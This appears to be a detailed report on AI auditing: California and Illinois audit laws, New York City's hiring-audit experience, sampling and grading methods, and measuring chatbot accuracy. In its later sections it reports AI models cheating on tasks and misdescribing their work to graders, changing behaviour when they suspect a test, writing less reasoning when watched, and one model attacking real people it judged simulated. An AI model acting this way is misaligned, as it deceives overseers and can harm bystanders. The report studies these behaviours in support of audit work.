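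SB 813 adds a voluntary higher status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and the Government Operations Agency will set the criteria for designating them. Companies have some incentive to hire designated auditors, because the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit against a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. Designated auditors may still have no common threshold to apply, because the final law has the agency consider existing standards and convene working groups instead of creating a commission to write safety standards, as the June draft would have done.

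### Which version of Adam's Law operates

Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, covers companion chatbots, roughly those that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) contains two versions of Section 21814, which sets out the audit duty. The second version applies if the Secretary of State files AB 1405 as law ("chapters" it) and AB 1405 takes effect on or before 1 January 2027. Otherwise, the first applies.

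The Secretary of State chaptered AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The bill has no clause that delays it as a whole, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its registry opens later, which affects only particular duties. The second version of section 21814 therefore operates.

Only the first version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The official digest at the head of the statute mentions perjury, which could mislead anyone who reads only the digest. The second version also omits detailed rules on independence, competence and payment, presumably because AB 1405 has its own. Under AB 1405, the auditor signs a statement that the audit followed that law, with no mention of perjury.

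AB 1405's independence rules may not cover the first child safety audits. The rules bind registered auditors, and the state has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, the same day by which the first audits are due. An operator could therefore commission its first audit in 2028 from an unregistered firm. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but its operative text doesn't define independence. To make its first report more credible, an operator could write AB 1405's independence rules into the audit contract.

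A chatbot that launches after 1 January 2029 needs an audit before release and another every two years after that. It also needs an extra audit before the operator releases any substantial modification for which its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. Because the operator writes the risk assessment, it largely controls whether the extra audit is required. If it wrongly judged a new memory feature harmless, it could release the feature without one.

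Auditors get access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, though the operator may make them read it on site and restrict their notes. The operator must keep this documentation, and an unredacted copy of the report, for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. Within 30 business days of receiving the audit, the operator sends a summary to the state's attorney general, with a company officer's assurance that it is accurate. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy, but must keep it confidential, so parents will depend on the high-level summary that the operator writes and posts on its website within 90 days of receiving the audit.

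Until 2032, the audit duty does not apply to operators whose gross revenue in the previous year was below $500 million. A companion app with $100 million in revenue and many teenage users could avoid an audit for five years after the law takes effect, although its other duties towards children begin in July 2027. Operators that ban child users are also exempt from the child safety audit, though they must check ages and publish a description of how they do so. Any children who get past those checks will be using a chatbot that no auditor has had to examine for child safety.

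### What a controls audit can miss

AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Under Adam's Law, the auditor reports whether the operator has established and followed policies and practices. The Illinois audit also covers compliance and internal controls. All three laws therefore mainly require audits of controls, which an operator can pass even if its chatbot does not keep children safe.

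To check the crisis referrals described in the previous section, which Adam's Law requires in similar terms, the auditor reads the operator's written protocol, confirms that a senior manager is responsible for it, and inspects the operator's own test. The chatbot gave a proper referral in all 100 test conversations, but every simulated child said directly that they wanted to die. The controls exist and the staff follow them, yet the chatbot could still fail three in ten of the children who only hint at suicidal thoughts, as in the earlier example.

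A careful auditor could notice the flaw, because the report must document the tests behind each safeguard. But Adam's Law does not require the auditor to probe the system.

The problem is worse for behaviour that is hard to define. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively or claiming a special understanding of the child. A company can easily write a policy against flattery, but an auditor has to examine conversations to tell whether it works. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025, its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed that process might well have found nothing wrong.

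Operators and auditors can agree to more than these laws require. Their contract could give the auditor test accounts, the full change history, logs that the auditor selects at random, and the right to run a stated number of new conversations.

### The objection about cost and conflicting rules

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed AB 1405 in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. TechNet, one of the associations, also raised concerns about SB 813. It warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own frameworks, so companies could face several sets of "best practices" that are technically incompatible.

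Supporters of the laws answer that the lack of standards is a reason to create them. AB 1405 now provides some of the professional rules that the letter said were missing. Adam's Law accepts an audit done for another law if the audit's scope is substantially similar, and SB 813 directs the state to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. The $500 million thresholds exempt small firms from the compulsory audits, at least until 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, which will require them to pay for audits.

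Reusing audits will save less money than this reply implies. An Illinois audit about catastrophic risk can hardly serve as a California audit about children, so a company covered by both laws should expect to pay for two. Companies would save more if several states adopted similar rules for the same kind of product.

Better evidence on cost would help. The industry's point about scarce auditors is stronger, because a shortage could lead to rushed audits. New York City's experience suggests that an official requirement can create a market for audits well before the audits are reliable.

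### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, and outsiders can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is breaking the law.

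The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. It sets no limit on bias, but a published audit that shows a large disparity could help someone sue for discrimination. The study puts the maximum penalty at about $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

The audits that did appear were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every one they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Three firms produced 56% of the reports. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real candidates. In some cases the auditor had generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats candidates.

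Missing data caused a more common problem. The audits compare groups by an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, which is above the four-fifths mark of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 in 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be about 1.27 times the men's.

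In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. They consider that case unlikely, but 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.8 if the missing applicants resembled the others. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' data was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

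Some of these faults stem from the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules left auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also did not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Most employers lease their tools from other companies, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the underlying software and training data. Operators that rent a model can have the same difficulty, so they should secure audit access in their contract with the supplier.

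Enforcement was weaker still. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's helpline to make test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

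Timko and Schmidt give the agency's side in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which has a stake in the law as one of the three leading auditors under it. The agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources to explain why it relied mainly on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It declined to set up a process for finding possible breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential problems.

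The city had taken its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. The regulator could act, but it depended on outsiders, who had no legal powers, to find the audits.

The newer laws avoid some of these problems. Revenue is much easier to check than how heavily a manager relies on a score, and California's attorney general will receive summaries without having to search for them. But Adam's Law creates no central public collection of reports, so researchers who want to compare chatbots will again have to search company websites. The attorney general also needs cause to request a full report, which may contain much of the evidence of a problem.

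### Who pays the auditor

All these laws let the audited company hire its own auditor. SB 813 permits payment at reasonable market rates but forbids designated auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 does not treat reasonable pay as a conflict of interest in itself. A flat fee removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an auditor that reports serious faults may still lose that client and put off others.

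Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. They also want a waiting period for people who move between audit firms and AI companies in either direction. AB 1405 imposes one only on people who move from the company to the auditor. Another proposal is a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US-listed companies.

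The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a framework, published by Anthropic in June 2026, that suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators so that they don't depend on any one developer. The framework would also leave evaluators generally free to publish their concerns about a developer's conduct. Pooled funding would make evaluators less likely to lose a client over an unfavorable report, though somebody would still have to choose who gets the work.

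Payment can also take forms other than a fee. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as the one it was investigating.

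Shared technology also threatens an auditor's independence, because similar models tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose a chatbot's own checks miss 10% of faults and an auditor's AI model also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both, but if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. The general formula for this share is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore treats the sharing of models, filters and hosting as a separate measure of independence. An auditor can reduce the problem by using a model from a different developer and having people check a sample of its verdicts.

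### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers and campaign groups can audit a system without the company's funding, but they often depend on the company to tolerate their tests. A tester who poses as a thirteen-year-old may break the product's terms of use, and the operator can close the account. Someone who probes a system's security may risk prosecution under computer-crime laws. Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual material involving children could create illegal material.

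AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors probably doesn't affect most outside testing. A university team that sends test prompts to a public chatbot and counts the failures is not assessing the company's internal controls. It is less clear whether the ban applies if a school district pays the team to judge whether the operator complies with Adam's Law.

The California laws do little to protect such testers. AB 1405 protects employees of auditing firms who report their employer's misconduct, and Adam's Law requires operators to accept reports of child safety incidents from third parties. Neither law stops an operator from suing or banning a tester who finds a fault.

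Brundage and colleagues call for targeted "safe harbours", which would protect testers who act in good faith and follow established practice. These conditions are meant to stop people using the protection as an excuse for real attacks or careless harm. It would matter a great deal who judged good faith, because operators given that role could withhold protection from their harshest critics.

Without such a law, a tester's best protection is written permission from the operator before the work starts. It should specify the accounts, methods and dates, what the tester may publish, and what to do if the system exposes private data. The operator should promise not to sue the tester or close the accounts for work within those limits. This promise doesn't bind prosecutors or the company that supplies the model, and it can't authorise creating illegal images. Testers need legal advice before running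 tests that might produce such images, and may also need to involve a body with legal authority to handle them.

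## Collecting and grading the evidence

Once auditors have access, they need conversations to judge. They can get these from usage records, probes sent through test accounts, or reports by people who saw something go wrong. For a homework chatbot, usage records show what children ask, and probes show how it would answer a dangerous question that no child has asked yet. A parent's complaint may reveal that a child acted on a bad answer, which the conversation alone wouldn't show.

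| Source | What it can estimate | What it misses | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | How often failures happen in real use | Conversations the operator doesn't keep; what users did afterwards | The operator; auditors and regulators with contractual or legal access |
| Probes | How often the system fails in chosen situations, including rare ones | How common those situations are | Anyone with an account, within the terms of use |
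| User reports and incident databases | Which kinds of harm occur, but not how often | Failures that nobody noticed or reported | The operator, for complaints; anyone, for public databases |

Reports are the hardest of these to turn into a rate. Forty complaints about bad medical advice in a month could mean 200 failures if users report one in five, or 2,000 if they report one in fifty. Complaints can also rise because the operator made the "report" button bigger. Public incident databases draw heavily on news stories, so they contain more dramatic events than everyday ones. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the obstacles to monitoring. Reports are most useful as leads, because one credible complaint can suggest what to search for in the records and which probes to write.

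Which evidence an auditor uses often depends on access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, which reviewed 58 papers on audits of whole AI systems, found that access to information and resources strongly influenced how researchers designed those audits. It also cites a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

### Drawing a sample

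A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of being selected, so the failure rate in the sample estimates the rate in the whole collection, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. The auditor, not the operator, should draw the sample.

An audit can miss incidents if its collection of transcripts is incomplete, even if it samples from them at random. In July 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed the model could have had internet access. The scan found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, where the model also had internet access.

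Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other logs. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that matched. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An auditor of a public chatbot should ask what the records leave out, such as deleted chats, private modes or customers whose contracts forbid storage.

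The auditor also has to decide whether to sample conversations or users. If one teenager has 300 conversations a month and another has three, a random sample of conversations will contain about 100 times as many from the first. Such a sample can be used to estimate how often conversations go wrong, but to learn what share of teenagers the chatbot has harmed, the auditor should sample users and read several of each user's conversations in order.

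If serious failures are too rare for a random sample to contain many, the auditor can take extra records from those that look suspicious and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose a chatbot had 100,000 conversations last month and a filter marked 2,000 of them as suspicious. The auditor has time to grade 1,000, so she takes 500 at random from the marked conversations and 500 at random from the rest.

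| Group | Conversations | Graded | Failures found | Conversations each graded record represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 500 | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| All others | 98,000 | 500 | 2 | 196 | 392 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 152 | – | 992 |

The sample contains far too many suspicious conversations, so its raw failure rate of 15% (152 in 1,000) is too high. Reweighting, which counts each record for the number of conversations it represents, gives an estimate of 992 failures in 100,000, or about 1%.

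The estimate depends heavily on the two failures among the ordinary conversations. Two in 500 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.4%, so the overall rate could be roughly 0.7% to 2%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have given a range about as wide, but the auditor would probably have had only about ten failures to study, instead of the 152 found by oversampling. Grading about 130 suspicious conversations and 870 others would give a more precise rate.

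In this example, an auditor who skipped the ordinary conversations would miss about 40% of all the failures, even though 500 of those conversations yielded only two.

### Clio: finding patterns without reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. Deleting names gives limited protection if a conversation also mentions a small village and an unusual job. Reading these conversations can also distress reviewers, and no team could read the millions of messages a large service receives each day.

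Anthropic's answer was Clio, a system that uses models to summarise and group conversations so that analysts see only the patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
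2. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
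6. Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

To measure Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

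The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts artificial conversations by topic, so an operator shouldn't quote it as Clio's accuracy at detecting harm. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the summaries can be wrong when users write slang or sarcasm, which matters for a service that teenagers use. They add that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it would also keep a single child in danger out of the results.

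Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool to enforce its rules. It sets no minimum cluster size, skips the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. This helped the company find a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. When an operator describes a tool as "privacy-preserving", an auditor should therefore ask which protections were on for each purpose.

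Clio can also show an auditor where an operator's filters make mistakes. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with how often its safety filters flagged that cluster. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the filters often flagged harmless requests for CV help and for Dungeons & Dragons monster statistics, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations. An auditor could take extra records from a cluster like that and reweight the results.

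*CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about attacks that try to extract private information from Clio's output. A minimum of, say, 50 chats per cluster protects a user only if the other 49 come from other real users, and an attacker with enough accounts could try to write those 49.

Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to give Clio a formal guarantee such as differential privacy because Clio produces free-text descriptions. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. Urania, a comparable system that Google researchers presented in 2025, provides this guarantee by adding random noise when it groups conversations and building its descriptions from keywords. The noise can hide small groups, so Urania is a poor tool for finding rare harms.

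### Rubrics and human graders

Graders decide whether each reply passes by using a rubric, which turns the pass rule into specific questions. For the crisis-referral requirement, one question might be whether the reply names a service that works in the UK. Yes-or-no questions like this are easier to apply consistently than a score from one to ten. The rubric should also include examples of borderline replies with the correct verdict. Graders shouldn't know which version of the chatbot wrote a reply, since they may expect the newer one to be better.

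The simplest way to test whether a rubric is clear is to have two people grade the same responses separately. Some disagreement is normal even among trained researchers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a literature review, reports that its researchers agreed on 82% of the first 50 papers they screened and settled the others by discussion.

A high rate of agreement between graders can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two people grade 100 replies. Both pass 86, both fail four, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the replies, but on only four of the 14 that at least one of them failed.

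Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Each of these graders fails 9% of replies, so they would agree on about 83.6% of replies if they assigned those verdicts at random. They actually agreed on 90%, which gives a kappa of (0.900 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This is low enough that the auditor should rewrite the rubric before trusting any failure rate based on it.

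### Models as graders

A model can grade far more responses than people can, at much lower cost. The report by Rao and colleagues lists the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring among its open questions. A sensible arrangement is to have a model grade every response and people grade a random sample, so the auditor can measure the model's mistakes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar when it used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor could still miss some cheating, AISI presents its results as lower bounds.

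People can also wrongly overrule a model that grades correctly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The automated grader marked some attempts as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader was wrong, based on what Fable had written about its work. A closer look showed that Fable had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed slightly from those in its code. Graders, whether people or models, should check the work itself and not rely on the model's account of it.

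A grading model from the same developer as the chatbot may share its blind spots. The graded text can also contain instructions aimed at the grader, especially if an attacker wrote part of the conversation. People should therefore check responses the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The share of responses that a grader flags is usually different from the share that really fail. The difference depends on the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable responses it passes. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of a chatbot's responses. If *f* is the true failure rate, then:

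0.08 = 0.90*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)

The first term on the right is the real failures that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving the equation gives *f* = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. The general formula is:

true failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A failure rate of 3.5% means about 353 real failures in 10,000 responses. The grader flags 318 of them, but it also flags 482 of the 9,647 acceptable responses, so six in ten of its flags are wrong. It passes 95% of acceptable responses, but these are so common that the 5% it flags outnumber the real failures.

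For the same reason, small errors in the specificity figure can change the corrected failure rate a great deal. Suppose the 95% came from a check in which the grader passed 190 of 200 acceptable responses. The true specificity could then be from about 91% to 97%, and the corrected failure rate from zero to about 6%. With 1,900 passes in 2,000, the range for the failure rate narrows to 2.3% to 4.5%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity or the flag rate. An auditor who reports a corrected failure rate of 3.5% should also report the range.

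The formula can also produce impossible results. If the same grader flagged only 4% of responses, the corrected rate would be negative. Unless the sample is small, a negative rate means the specificity figure is wrong or out of date.

Reweighting is another way to correct for the grader's mistakes. People regrade a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones. If they find failures in 40% of the flagged sample and 0.4% of the unflagged sample, they can estimate 320 failures among all 800 flagged responses and about 37 among the other 9,200, an overall failure rate of 3.6%. This takes more human work each time, but it doesn't depend on an old measurement of the grader's accuracy.

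### Why the grader needs rechecking

A grader's sensitivity and specificity depend on the kind of response it is grading. If an update makes the chatbot's mistakes subtler, the grader may catch only 60% of them, down from 90%. With specificity still at 95%, the true failure rate could rise from about 3.5% to 5.5% while the operator's chart showed 8% of responses flagged both before and after the update.

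Conversely, changing the grader can make a chatbot look more reliable when the chatbot itself hasn't changed. If the operator adopts a new grader with 98% specificity and the same sensitivity, the flag rate falls from 8% to about 5%, which the operator might announce as an improvement.

An operator should keep a set of responses that people have graded, and run the automated grader on it whenever the grader's model or instructions change. The old and new graders should both grade the same current responses for a while, so that the operator can tell a change in the grader from a change in the chatbot. After an update to the chatbot, people also have to grade a fresh sample of its responses, because the old set contains none of the new kinds of mistake. An operator that rents its grading model should record the exact version, since the supplier may replace it.

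### Do models behave differently when tested?

Even perfect grading of probes measures only how a system responds to probes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described tests that included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

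The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was sure it was being tested, or behaved differently, in 96% of cases. If a model wondered about tests just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion would not help it distinguish tests from ordinary work. The figure also comes from alignment tests, so it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would suspect that a short homework question from a test account was a test.

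A clean result is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it may then behave better than usual. The trend extends beyond this model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

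Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one test, peralice added a sentence to tell the model that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". This cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task designed to tempt it from 34% of attempts to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, cheating in 53% of attempts instead of 57%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one task, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing.

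In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

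These findings may be compatible. The sentence in peralice's experiment mentioned a test but also hinted at its purpose, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's study. If so, an auditor should worry less about whether a model notices a test than about whether it can guess the test's purpose. A probe that looks like a child safety test is probably worse than one that merely looks artificial.

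Developers could publish more about how awareness of being tested affects their models' behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

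Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the researchers found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that can wrongly convince itself that real people are fake may also do so outside a test.

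### Comparing probes with usage records

An auditor with usage records can check whether results from probes carry over to ordinary use. The comparison should cover the same model version, dates and kind of request, and use the same grader. If a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines in 2% of probes but in 6% of similar real conversations, the model may be behaving better when it detects a probe, or the auditor may have written easier questions than users ask.

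To tell these explanations apart, the auditor can turn real requests into probes. The auditor must first remove personal details, but should keep the spelling mistakes, missing context and odd phrasing. If these probes fail 6% of the time, the original ones were unrealistic, either too easy or recognisable as tests. If they still fail only 2% of the time, the cause is probably something else, such as the account settings, the user's stored history or the earlier part of the conversation.

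AISI used a related method to study suspicion. It ran summaries of tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code through its simulated workplace for coding agents. This helped it separate suspicion caused by an implausible task from suspicion caused by the simulated surroundings.

Long conversations are harder to replay because a user's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. If the chatbot answers differently in the replay, the user's original follow-up may make no sense. A tester or another model then has to play the user, which makes the conversation less realistic.

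Outside researchers usually lack the records to make these comparisons. One solution is to place them inside the company. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site and examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

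### When the operator recognises the auditor

An operator may also be able to spot a test. Auditors' accounts can stand out if they share an email domain or payment card, were all created on the same day, or send similar messages at regular intervals. The operator could then give those accounts stricter filters, a better model or faster human review.

Volkswagen did the equivalent with its diesel cars. Their software detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls, which it otherwise left partly off. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

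An operator might have honest reasons for treating researchers' accounts differently. It might give them higher usage limits or early access to a new version, or switch off some filters so that security tests can run. The results would still not describe what ordinary users get.

The usual safeguard is to send some probes from undeclared accounts, which the operator doesn't know belong to the auditor. The auditor buys ordinary subscriptions, uses different devices and networks, and spreads the messages over normal hours. Some accounts should be several weeks old and have a realistic history, because memory can affect the replies. The auditor randomly assigns each probe to a declared or an undeclared account. If 10 of 500 probes fail on declared accounts and 30 of 500 on undeclared ones, the gap is four percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 6.4. A gap that large is unlikely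 to be chance, but a gradual rollout that reached only some accounts could cause it. The operator's records of which version and filters served each account should show whether it did.

Secret test accounts conflict with the advice to get written permission for named accounts. The operator could approve the methods and the number of accounts in advance, while a lawyer or another third party holds the list of names until testing ends. The product team then can't favour the accounts, and the auditor can still prove that the operator permitted the tests.

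## Measuring accuracy in use

Before calculating a chatbot's error rate, an auditor has to decide what counts as an error. A multiple-choice answer is quick to mark right or wrong, but a chatbot's answer to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" might contain fifteen statements, most of them true, one out of date and one with a link to the wrong page.

### What counts as an error

The usual method is to split an answer into separate claims and check each one. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models answer questions about political news, uses a model to list every statement that might be checkable. It then drops any claim that doesn't make sense on its own, is too vague to check, combines two assertions or changes the answer's meaning. Fact-checkers compare the remaining claims with outside evidence, taking into account the answer's date. They mark a claim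 false only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, so ambiguous and disputed claims count as true.

This rule keeps the graders' own opinions out of the result, but it tends to produce a low error rate. Checking claims one at a time can also miss an answer that misleads as a whole. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and EBU, 2025), a large study of answers about the news, gives an example. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. The source recorded 219 weather disasters, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of them, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Both of ChatGPT's numbers appear in the source, so a hurried grader could pass them. The rubric therefore needs a separate question about whether the whole answer would mislead a reader.

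An error rate also needs a stated unit, such as claims or answers. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 claims, an operator could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy even though about a third of answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, assuming errors are independent).

### Five measures of accuracy

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers checked (or wrong claims as a share of claims) | Treats a wrong middle name and a wrong dose alike |
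| Severity-weighted error | Total weight of all errors, divided by the number of answers checked | Depends on weights that somebody has to choose |
| Source support | Share of cited claims that the cited source backs up | A bad or outdated source can support a false claim |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct | A well-calibrated system can still be wrong often |
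| Refusal rate | Questions the system declines, as a share of questions asked | Lumps sensible refusals together with unhelpful ones |

Weighting errors by severity can change which of two systems performs better. Suppose version A of a health chatbot makes 60 minor errors and ten serious ones in 1,000 answers, while version B makes 30 minor, eight serious and two dangerous ones. Version B has the lower error rate, 4% against 7%. But if a minor error counts as 1, a serious one as 5 and a dangerous one as 100, version B has the worse score, 0.27 per answer against 0.11. They would tie if a dangerous error counted as 20. Calculation can't determine whether 20 or 100 is right, so the auditor should fix the weights before testing and publish the number of errors at each level.

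Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. A correct claim may link to an irrelevant page, so the reader can't use the link to check it. A false claim may also have the support of an outdated source. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. An auditor should also report how many claims have no citation, since a system could otherwise improve its score by citing sources only for claims that are easy to match to one.

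To measure calibration, the auditor groups answers by their stated confidence. Suppose a chatbot gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 480 (80%) are right, and another 400 with 60% confidence, of which 240 (60%) are right. It is overconfident by ten points in the larger group and has no gap in the smaller one. The calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, which is six points here. A chatbot that gave 72% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of zero on the same questions, because 720 of the 1,000 answers are right, but users could not use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

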